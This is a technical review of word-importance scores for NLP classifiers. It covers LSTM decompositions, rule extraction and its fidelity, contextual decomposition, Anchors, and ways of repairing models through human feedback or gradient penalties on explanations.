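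Write cⱼ for the memory after word j. The score for class i is Wᵢ · (o ⊙ tanh(c)), calculated from the final memory c. Here tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, o is a gate that decides how much of each number to output, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Wᵢ holds the weights for the class. The memory starts at zero, so the final tanh(c) is the sum of the changes that happened at each word. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the exponential of the class score splits exactly into one factor per word:

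βᵢⱼ = exp(Wᵢ · [o ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))])

A factor of 1 means the word made no difference to the class, and a factor of 2 means it doubled the class's weight relative to a neutral word.

These factors are misleading when the network forgets. Suppose the memory is a single number and o and Wᵢ are both 1. The first word sets the memory to 2. The second word adds nothing, but its forget gate keeps only a tenth of the memory, leaving 0.2. The first word gets a factor of 2.62, although only a tenth of what it added remains, and the second gets 0.46.

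Murdoch and Szlam found that such cases produced many false positives, so they corrected for the forget gates. They multiplied what each word added by all the later forget gates, which gives the amount that survives to the end, and then calculated how tanh changes as these amounts are summed in order. In the example, the first word now gets 1.22 and the second gets 1. The factors multiply to 1.22 in both versions, so an analyst cannot use the product to choose between them. With the correction, however, a word like "not" would get a factor of 1 and look irrelevant if it acted only by erasing what came before it.

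To find phrases, Murdoch and Szlam first looked for runs of consecutive words whose factors for a class were all above 1.1. This gave a list of candidates far shorter than the list of all possible phrases. For each candidate they went to every place where it occurs, multiplied the factors of its words, and averaged the products separately for each class. The phrase's score is the ratio of the two averages. Here is the calculation for "hidden gem" in two restaurant reviews, again with invented numbers:

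| | Factors for positive | Product | Factors for negative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1.2 × 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second review | 1.2 × 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 3.0 | | 0.3 |

The ratio is 3.0/0.3 = 10 in favour of positive, so "hidden gem" becomes a rule for positive with a score of 10. The program sorts all the phrases from highest to lowest score, searches a new review for each in turn, and returns the class of the first one it finds. If "horrible horrible horrible" had a score of 25 for negative, the program would classify a review containing both phrases as negative.

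The rules for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset of film reviews, include "deeply satisfying" and "the whole family" for positive reviews, and "waste of time" and "fart jokes" for negative ones. An engineer might not want "the whole family" or "fart jokes" as rules, because they describe a kind of film and not the reviewer's opinion of it, and an auditor would want to test them.

Murdoch and Szlam also adapted the procedure to WikiMovies, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about films with matching Wikipedia articles. Their LSTM processes the question and then an article, and estimates the probability that each possible answer in the article, such as a name, is correct. They kept only phrases that end at a possible answer, and let a placeholder stand for any name. This produced rules such as "written by" followed by a name, but also "starring Ben Affleck", which can only give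 the answer Ben Affleck.

| Accuracy | Yelp reviews | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 80.1% |
| Rules from scores corrected for forgetting | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| Rules from uncorrected scores | 81.2% | 69.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 57.4% |

Comparing the last three rows gives the best evidence here for word scores. The procedure was almost the same for each, so if the scores had carried no information, the three sets of rules should have done about equally well. On film reviews, the correction no longer helped. The LSTM got 87.3% right, while the rules got 76.2% or 77.4% with the two LSTM-specific scores and 68.0% with gradients.

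The comparison between the rules and the LSTM is less informative than it looks, because a list of phrases can be accurate without describing how any particular network works. On the film reviews, a simple method that only counts words had already reached 82.6% accuracy, better than any of the extracted rules. On Yelp, *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports 94.3% accuracy for a linear model trained on short phrases. Neither model had access to the LSTM, so their results show that phrases predict the sentiment of reviews very well by themselves. These models don't replace a short list of rules, because they use far more numbers than a person could read.

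### Accuracy, fidelity and coverage

Murdoch and Szlam write that their WikiMovies rules approximate the LSTM with less than 6% error. This figure is the difference between two accuracies, 80.1% and 74.3%. An auditor needs the fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. The paper doesn't report fidelity, and the two accuracies give only a range for it.

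Yelp has only two classes, so the rules disagree with the LSTM exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The LSTM was wrong on 4.7% of the reviews and the rules on 13.5%. They would disagree on 8.8% of reviews if the rules were wrong everywhere the LSTM was, and on 18.2% if the two were never wrong on the same review. Fidelity was therefore between 81.8% and 91.2%. On WikiMovies, where many answers are possible, fidelity can't have been above 94.2% but could have been below 55%.

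Murdoch and Szlam print some film reviews that the LSTM classified correctly and the rules did not. "This is a great subject for a movie, but Hollywood has squandered the opportunity" matched the rule that "is a great" signals a positive review. A review that called a film a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" matched the rule that "mess" signals a negative one. Each rule is sensible, but the rest of the sentence outweighs the phrase it matches. The rules leave out what the LSTM had learned about handling such sentences.

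To measure fidelity properly, the auditor runs the network on inputs that weren't used to make the rules and records how often the rules agree with it. He also records their coverage, the share of inputs to which any rule applies. For example, a list of rules might apply to 900 of 1,000 new reviews and agree with the network on 810 of them. The other 100 get a default answer of "positive", which agrees with the network on 60. The coverage is then 90%, the agreement where a rule applies is also 90%, and the fidelity is 87%. That 87% should be compared with the fidelity of a program that always answers "positive", which would be 50% if the network calls half of all reviews positive. Murdoch and Szlam don't report the coverage or length of their lists, or explain what happens to a text that matches no rule.

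The length of a rule list matters because a list with one rule for every input could have perfect fidelity and explain nothing. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports both fidelity and the number of rules for a different kind of network, one that classifies the points of a graph. On one dataset, its method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6%.

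### What one number per word leaves out

Even perfectly computed scores can fail to determine the rule. Let x₁ and x₂ each represent one word, with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. One model outputs the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both words are present. A second outputs the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each word raises the output by itself. A third outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one of the words is present.

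Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline, here (0, 0), to the input, here (1, 1). At a fraction α of the way along this line, x₁ and x₂ both equal α. For the product, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1/2. For the average, the slope is 1/2 everywhere. For the third model, the slope is 1 − x₂, which also averages 1/2. Each word gets a score of 1/2 in all three models.

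| | Both words needed: x₁x₂ | Each word helps: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | Either word is enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

The two words play identical roles in each model, so a method that treats them alike must give them equal scores. If the scores must also add up to the total change of 1, each score has to be 1/2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley method both meet these two conditions, and any other method that meets them would give the same scores.

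Occlusion does tell the three models apart, because its scores don't have to add up to the total change. But in the third model it gives both words a score of 0, so an analyst looking for high scores would miss them. With more than two words, removing them one at a time can't reveal the effect of every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra word.

High scores for both words in "total number" don't tell the engineer whether the network needs the whole phrase or would respond to either word alone. Rule extraction uses many inputs, and some questions will contain "total" without "number", which can help settle this. But the useful evidence in those questions is the network's prediction, which anyone can see without scoring the words.

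### Scores for phrases

Murdoch, Liu and Yu responded to this problem by scoring phrases directly. Their method, contextual decomposition, also works on LSTMs. It splits the memory at every step into a part that comes only from the chosen phrase and a part that involves anything else. When the network multiplies two quantities, each already split in this way, the result is

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂

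where β is the phrase's part and γ is the rest. Only the first term counts towards the phrase, and the other three go to the rest. Functions like tanh don't split so neatly. The method therefore adds the inputs of tanh in every possible order and averages what each one contributes, which is the idea behind the Shapley method. At the end, the phrase's part of the memory gives its score.

With phrase scores, an analyst can measure an interaction by subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase. Suppose, for illustration, that "not bad" scores 1, "not" scores −0.5 and "bad" scores −2. The interaction is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, a strong sign that the network treats the combination differently from its parts. The same subtraction distinguishes the three models above, if we score each set of words by the output when only those words are present. The interaction is 1 for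 the model that needs both words, 0 for the average, and −1 for the model that needs either.

Murdoch and colleagues calculated interactions for negations labelled positive in the film dataset, such as "isn't a bad film", and for those labelled negative, such as "isn't very interesting". Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups. Occlusion can also be extended to phrases, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

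They also tested whether the methods could find a phrase whose sentiment differs from the surrounding text's. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other four methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. They then collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. The corrected scores behind the 2017 rules got 0 because they tended to rate the negative phrases higher than the positive ones, which makes it less surprising that those rules failed on "is a great".

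It is less clear that contextual decomposition is more faithful, because scores do well on the test by agreeing with people's labels for the phrases, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful. Perhaps "favorite" did push the LSTM towards negative when it followed "used to be", in which case the other methods were right about that sentence. Those methods measure what the word did in its context, whereas contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase would contribute by itself. The second is more useful for writing rules, since a rule has to work in other sentences. The comparison may also have been unfair to integrated gradients, which needed a special baseline made of full stops and gave unusable results for about 6% of the Yelp reviews.

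*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that contextual decomposition can only approximate a phrase's effect, because the words of a text interact in nonlinear ways, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error. Murdoch and colleagues computed phrase scores but did not go on to build a new list of rules and measure whether it matched the LSTM better than the old one.

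### If-then rules with a guarantee

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) begin with a weakness of LIME, their own earlier method. LIME gave "not" a positive score in a sentence containing "not bad". A user who applied that score to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to have a positive effect there too. The scores don't indicate how far they apply beyond the sentence they came from.

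An anchor is a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer if certain words of an input are kept, whatever the other words are. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" are present, the model predicts positive. To check the rule, a program makes many copies of the sentence, keeping the anchor's words and replacing others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The rule's precision is the share of these copies that get the original answer. Its coverage is the probability that it applies to a copy in which any word could be replaced.

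The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one word at a time. At each stage the program keeps the ten most promising rules and uses most of its samples on those that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule when the samples give statistical confidence that its precision is at least 95%. It then chooses the accepted rule with the widest coverage, because a rule that repeats the entire sentence always passes but has almost no coverage.

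Anchors can distinguish a model that needs two words to make a prediction from a model that needs only one of the two, even when both models give the words the same scores. The anchor has to contain both words for the first model but only one for the second. Anchors also compactly express overstability, where a model keeps its answer when the input changes in ways that should change it. For a photograph of a dog, one question-answering system had the single word "What" as an anchor, and it answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

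Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a system's answers to new questions about two photographs, or to say that they didn't know. With one LIME explanation, 57.5% of their predictions were correct for the first photograph and 76.3% for the second. The LIME scores did not help with the first photograph, where 61.5% of predictions were correct without any explanation. With one anchor, 93.0% and 98.9% were correct, but the students made predictions for far fewer questions than with LIME, 32% instead of 72% for the first photograph and 27% instead of 54% for the second. They seem to have recognized when the anchor applied.

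The 95% guarantee covers only altered copies of one sentence, not everything people write. "The plot is bad and the jokes are not funny" contains both "not" and "bad", but it isn't the sort of sentence the program makes from "This movie is not bad". Anchors for inputs near a model's decision boundary can also be so long that they apply to almost no other inputs, and two anchors can give opposite predictions for the same input.

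Ribeiro and colleagues describe a whole model by picking a small set of anchors that together cover as many inputs as possible. For a model predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half. They report this only for data in tables. Text should be harder to cover, since most phrases are rare.

Anchors are good evidence that a person can describe parts of a model's behaviour with readable rules. But they don't show that word scores can be turned into rules, because the search that finds them uses only the model's outputs. The same is true of rules that a language model proposes and researchers check by editing inputs.

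### Rules for whole transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which process all the words of a text together and have no forget gates, so the LSTM methods can't be applied to them directly. Few published studies build rules from a transformer's word scores and measure the rules' fidelity on new texts. The closest results from 2026 are mixed and concern related methods.

One difficulty is that general rules require combining scores from many inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined this for features inside a network, using scores based on the Shapley method. Scores computed for a particular sentence predicted the direction in which a feature would push the output better than averaged scores did, because averaging destroyed this information. Averaging made no difference to the ranking of features by importance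 once the researchers compared only features that were active in the sentence. Words aren't internal features, but the phrase scores of 2017 were also averages, and "is a great" failed because it pushed in different directions in different reviews.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on fidelity in *J-Miner*. They trained small transformers for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm, then looked for short rules that reproduce the transformers' decisions on new texts. Each rule adds up weights for a few yes-or-no conditions. In one version, the conditions are whether certain words occur in the text. In the other, they are readings from inside the transformer, translated into words. For example, the reading "worse" can be active for a gloomy review that never uses the word.

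On five tasks, rules using 32 words from the text had an average fidelity of 74.6%, compared with 80.4% for a single internal reading and 91.6% for 16 readings. Gao and colleagues chose the words by how strongly they were associated with the transformer's decisions, without using word-importance scores, so better scores might have improved the 32-word rules. The researchers also tried every possible pair of words. Across six tasks, the best pairs averaged only 65.8%, compared with 82.1% for the best pairs of readings, so no scoring method could have found a much better two-word rule. The experiment doesn't test longer lists of whole phrases, like those for Yelp, which might do better.

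This suggests that the vocabulary of the rules can matter more than how the rules are chosen. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) raises the same problem for transformers that grade essays. Its simpler models of the graders matched the official marking criteria poorly on spelling, grammar and punctuation. The paper does not establish whether the graders were at fault or the simpler models' features were too crude to express what the graders did. It recommends comparing several sets of features on essays not used to fit the explanations, then examining individual essays where the explanation and the grader disagree.

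An older result suggests that some of a network's workings may have no short description. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) tried to describe a network's internal features with rules that apply when at least M of N conditions hold, which covers both "all of these" and "any of these". In the inner layers, it often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough. Gao and colleagues had an easier task because they only had to reproduce the final decision.

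They also checked the 281 new texts that the transformers got wrong, which matter most to an auditor. A rule that described only the task would get these texts right and so fail to match the transformer. The rules based on internal readings matched 66.2% of the transformers' decisions on these texts, and the rules based on words matched 50.9%, about the same as chance. When the researchers kept the same readings but set the weights using the correct labels instead of the transformers' decisions, the rules still matched 63.7%. Most of what these rules captured about the transformers' mistakes must therefore have come from the readings, which an analyst who sees only the words and their scores does not have.

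## The case that people can repair a model by correcting its word scores

If a newsgroup classifier relies on the names of frequent posters, its developers can collect messages from other people and retrain it, but labelled messages cost money and the new ones may have quirks of their own. Defenders of word scores propose that people correct the model's explanations instead. Someone who sees a poster's name highlighted knows that the name has nothing to do with religion, and the training data don't contain that information. If the developers can get it into the model, one click might replace many new examples.

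*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies of this idea and describes a three-step loop. Developers show people explanations of the model's behaviour, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model. They can do this once or repeat it until the remaining faults are small. The update can change the model's internal numbers directly, or it can change the training data or what the training process rewards.

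### Correcting words one at a time

The idea is older than today's language models. From 2009, Kulesza and colleagues developed "explanatory debugging" for programs that sorted emails and other texts. A user could ask why a message was going into a certain folder, and the program answered in words and with a bar chart of word weights, which the user could adjust. The program was a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that keeps a weight for each word and class and combines them. Because the model calculates its result from these weights, they are faithful scores, and a user who lowers one changes the model.

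Even here it is hard to know how large a correction should be. When users of another Naive Bayes classifier marked a word as relevant, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) raised its weight by 20% for the class it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni observe that this worked well but nobody knows why, or whether 20% is the best choice.

Most models have no single number for each word that a person could adjust. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues changed the training data instead. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to look at LIME scores for ten newsgroup messages and mark the words that should not matter. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated this for three rounds. The classifier generalised better after every round.

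That classifier treated a message as an unordered collection of words, so a word that no longer occurs in training cannot affect its predictions. It could still learn to rely on another useless word that tends to occur with the deleted one, which is a good reason to repeat the process. Deleting a word also removes its legitimate uses. People who judge one prediction at a time can make corrections that each look sensible but make the model worse overall.

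### Switching off parts of a network

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) avoided both problems by asking people about what the network had learned as a whole. It used convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along a text. Each detector responds to runs of two, three or four words and keeps only its strongest response, called a feature. The networks had 30 features, and a final layer multiplied each one by a weight for each class to reach a decision.

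To show people what a feature responds to, the researchers traced its value back to the words with layer-wise relevance propagation. Suppose a unit k in the network has relevance Rₖ, and an earlier unit j contributed zⱼₖ to its value. Unit j then receives its proportional share:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ zⱼ′ₖ) × Rₖ

If two units contributed 2 and 1, they receive two thirds and one third of the relevance. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the words. It then makes a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activated the feature, with stronger phrases in larger type.

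Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested. If a cloud full of phrases like "love my" and "loves his" belonged to a feature that the network used as evidence for a negative review, something was wrong. In the repair experiments, the researchers disabled a feature when the majority's choice did not match the class favoured by the network's weights. They did this by adding a mask Q to the final layer:

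p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W holds the weights, b is a constant for each class, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Q starts as all ones, and setting one of its columns to zero disconnects the matching feature from every class. The researchers then froze the detectors and retrained only the final layer on the original data, so the network could not rebuild a disabled feature, but it could give more weight to another feature that responded to the same words.

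The doubts about whether scores are faithful hardly apply here. Each detector covers at most four words, so researchers can trace a feature's value through the network's arithmetic to the exact phrase that produced it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that relevance propagation picks out the same phrase. Their method worked less well on LSTMs that read the text in both directions, where a feature can depend on every word. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that people had rated highest harmed the model less than disabling the middle ten. The researchers suspect that the word clouds misrepresented those features.

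#### Could people judge the features?

The first experiment with convolutional networks tested people's judgement. The researchers used very small training sets, 500 restaurant reviews and 100 product reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect accidents of the data. They ranked the features by the workers' answers and disabled ten at a time. They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight.

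| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The workers could evidently tell useful features from useless ones, since the damage follows their ranking on both datasets. But the result is weak as a repair, because removing the worst features helped slightly on one dataset and hurt slightly on the other, and the improvement of 0.011 is well within the variation between runs.

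#### Could people reduce gender bias?

The second experiment used a classifier that labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. Such classifiers often mislabel female surgeons and male nurses because of the gender imbalance in both occupations. Another classifier detected abusive messages and tended to flag harmless texts about women. The researchers told the workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

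To measure bias, they calculated the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then added up how far each was from the overall error rate to get a gap. For example, if the overall rate is 10%, the rate for men 5% and the rate for women 20%, the gap is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. They calculated this gap separately for false positives and false negatives.

| | Original | After workers' choices | After one annotator's choices |
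|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies:** macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| **Abusive messages:** macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |
| False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the workers cut one gap by about a third and the other by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. On the abusive messages, they made both gaps larger, because many features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably called such phrases abusive, so they kept those features. Perhaps the network relied on them more heavily once 12 other features were removed.

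The researchers then asked a single annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases included gender words, whatever else they contained. This further improved the results on the biographies. On the abusive messages, the annotator disabled 18 of the 30 features. The gaps fell below their original size, but only by about as much as they varied between runs, and macro F1 fell by 0.040. A program with a list of gender words could have applied the same rule to the word clouds, without the human judgement that the method was supposed to use and that had contributed to the problem.

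#### Could people make a classifier work elsewhere?

In the third experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another. One classifier learned to separate Christianity from atheism in newsgroup messages. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers removed about 14 features, many of which responded to posters' names such as Keith and Schneider. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

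This is the most convincing result in the paper. A shortcut helps only on texts from the same source as the training data, so a successful repair should produce a small loss on those texts and a larger gain on other texts, as happened here. However, the experiment doesn't include a comparison with disabling 14 features at random, and a network with fewer features may generalise better regardless of which ones are disabled.

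The gains were smaller when the shortcut was less obvious. A classifier trained on clothing reviews had learned that "my 3 year old" signals a positive review. After the workers picked six features to disable, its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.7% on music reviews and from 79.2% to 79.7% on mixed products.

The method also becomes laborious with larger models, since even the smaller standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer. If one feature responds to several patterns, disabling it may remove good patterns along with bad ones.

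### Penalising high scores

Developers can also leave the network's parts alone and change what training rewards. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures how wrong the answers are. In 2017, Ross and colleagues added a penalty for reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write this loss as

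L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error on input x with correct label y. In the second, ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and m is a mask that is 1 for each part of the input that should not matter and 0 for the rest. This term grows when the output is sensitive to a masked part, and λ sets its weight relative to the first term. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small, which tends to make its output smoother. For text, the researchers penalise the gradient norm at the embeddings of the masked words.

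Some researchers apply the penalty to attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a transformer draws on each word when it processes the others. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) does this on six text datasets and suggests that it may work better for models like BERT, which process each word using the whole text, than for models like GPT-Neo, which use only the text up to that word.

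The penalty suits cases where deleting a word would remove information the model needs. Hate-speech classifiers often treat the names of groups, such as "muslims" or "black", as signs of hate regardless of context. Without these words, a classifier could hardly recognise an attack on the people they name. Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, kept the group names in the text and penalised the classifier for giving them high scores.

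*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets users apply this kind of penalty with a mouse. It shows a training text with the model's word scores as highlights. If the user clicks "muslims" and chooses "remove", the program sets that word's target score to 0. Choosing "add" sets it to 1. The user can also pick a word from a ranked list and remove it from every text at once. The program then retrains the model with an extra loss term for the distance between the scores and their targets. For example, if a word scores 0.6 and its target is 0, the penalty is 0.36 with squared differences or 0.6 with absolute ones.

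Lee and colleagues first tested corrections to individual texts. They trained a transformer to recognise positive and negative film reviews, then tried it on reviews from other sources.

| Accuracy | No correction | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 93.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Amazon products | 89.1% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Yelp restaurants | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
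| Other film reviews | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

These are large improvements, and the model lost no accuracy on its own dataset. The abstract claims gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain in the published tables is 12.5 points, on the other film reviews.

The results for hate speech are much weaker. The researchers removed group names in six ways, applying one of the two penalties to the texts the model had classified correctly, the texts it had misclassified, or all of them. They tested each version on three outside datasets. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell in 8, and none of the six versions improved on all three datasets. On one dataset, the uncorrected model scored 64.5% and the corrected versions scored between 59.3% and 67.9%. A developer who could not test every version on outside data could not tell whether the correction had helped.

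Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for this fault. If a repaired model stops flagging harmless sentences about Muslims but starts missing some real attacks, its accuracy may not change. FIND's separate error rates for men and women are more informative.

### Who gave the feedback

XMD's accuracy figures come from experiments that used existing sets of words in place of users' corrections. For the film reviews, Lee and colleagues used a collection of words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For hate speech, they used Kennedy and colleagues' list of group names. Both sources reflect human knowledge, but using them skips the step the tool is for, in which a person looks at the model's highlights and notices what is wrong. The experiments therefore show what a penalty can do with good corrections, but not whether users would supply them.

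The researchers timed two graduate students on 50 texts. Correcting the highlights took about 60 seconds per text, compared with about 110 seconds for marking the important words from scratch. The saving is useful, but two people are too few to show how much it would vary.

Simulated feedback is less common in the earlier literature. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tabulate in their survey, ten used real people, four simulated them, and one did not report which. But the people mostly corrected simple models. Seven of the studies used feedback that marked individual words or adjusted their scores, and in all seven the model was a traditional classifier that ignored word order. The survey therefore has no example of the procedure that XMD automates, in which people correct a neural network by clicking on highlighted words.

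The survey's closest case is a 2021 study by Yao and colleagues, who repaired BERT and a related model by asking people to write out their reasoning. For instance, a person might write that if "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, the scores of both words and of their interaction should go up. According to the survey, this takes more expertise than clicking.

Simulated feedback is probably better than the feedback real people would give. In one of the simulated studies, a program chose 20% of the words as relevant and then answered every question consistently. According to research that the survey cites, real people correct the few words that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and those without training are poor at adjusting numerical weights. FIND's workers made the abuse classifier more biased even though they answered the question they were asked, a problem that a simulation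 starting from the right answers would not have revealed.

### Whether the model stops using the word

When a developer deletes a word from the vocabulary or cuts off a feature, the model can no longer use it. A penalty only lowers a score, and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) warns that a classifier could lower the score without changing which words it relies on. Earlier researchers often checked their repairs with the same scores they had trained the model to improve. Those scores must change for a repair to work, but a change doesn't prove that it worked. The paper proposes checking scores from other methods, which training has not directly altered.

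The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section shows how this could happen. At x = 2 a gradient penalty adds nothing to the loss, although the output depends on x. Training could satisfy the penalty by making the output flat near the words in the training texts, even if it still depends on whether those words are present. A penalty based on integrated gradients would detect this case but miss others, such as min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where x₂ scores 0 although the output depends on it.

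Ghitu and colleagues tried to close this loophole by penalising the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of the input. They replaced the middle term of the loss with

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, for all changes ξ smaller than a limit ε

In the example, if ε is greater than 1, the search can move x from 2 to below 1, where the slope is 1, so the penalty is no longer zero. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers approximate it. For text, they replace the masked words with others from a list of suspect words, either at random or by searching for the replacements that produce the largest gradients.

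Only one of their six datasets is text, a set of film reviews. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. A model that relied on these words would be right about half the time overall, and almost never when the word didn't match the review's sentiment. They report accuracy averaged over groups of reviews and accuracy on the worst group.

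| Training of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on the gradient at the text itself | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Penalty on the largest gradient, random replacements | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Penalty on the largest gradient, searched replacements | 86.8% | 83.0% |

This is good evidence that a penalty can remove much of a model's reliance on a word rather than just hide it, because the test measures the model's answers instead of its word scores. It also suggests that the plain gradient penalty leaves much of that reliance in place. But the worst-group figures varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the plain penalty and 12 for the best one. No person took part, and an automatic method supplied the list of suspect words, so the experiment did not test whether people can find the fault.

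Another result casts doubt on whether the corrections themselves improve the model. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the number of corrections, which were supplied as masks, and kept the other settings the same, every method that also kept the model's internal numbers small did about as well as before. If a model improves almost as much with hardly any corrections, its improvement is weak evidence that the corrections help. They suspect that in many earlier studies this general smoothing, which requires no knowledge of which features are irrelevant, produced most of the improvement or was at least necessary for it. They studied image classifiers, so somebody should repeat the test with text.

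They also acknowledge that a model with several shortcuts may rely more on the others when training suppresses one. A hate-speech classifier that can no longer use "muslims" might use "mosque" instead. The person giving feedback would then have to inspect the new scores and give feedback again, as Ribeiro and colleagues' workers did.

Repairs can also lower accuracy, because a penalty can suppress useful information along with the shortcut. On photographs of skin lesions, the plain gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The versions of the penalty that searched a neighbourhood improved both figures, so the loss was avoidable.

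Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repair a network by editing one layer instead of retraining the whole network. They take an input with a misleading pattern and a clean copy of it. They then use integrated gradients, with the corrupted input as the baseline, to estimate which layer is most responsible for the difference, and edit that layer so that the corrupted input produces the same internal signals as the clean one. With one clean example, they reduced the success rate of a planted trigger from 99.9% to 1.3% on a standard set of small photographs, while overall accuracy stayed at 93.7%.

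All their experiments are on images. A text version might compare a sentence with and without a trigger word, but deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning in a way that removing a coloured patch from a skin photograph does not. The scores also have a different use here, because the program uses them to locate the edit, rather than a person using them to find the fault. For the skin photographs, the researchers covered the patches by hand, so they knew the fault before computing any scores.

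## The case against inferring model behaviour from word scores

Analysts usually use word-importance scores to predict what a model would do with a different text, such as whether its answer would change if someone replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". Sceptics argue that the scores predict this poorly. They cite a mathematical proof, models that give the same answer after almost every word of a question is removed, and scoring methods that rank the same words in different orders.

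### Different models with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that are linear as well as complete (their scores add up to the change in output). A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley method. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2024.)

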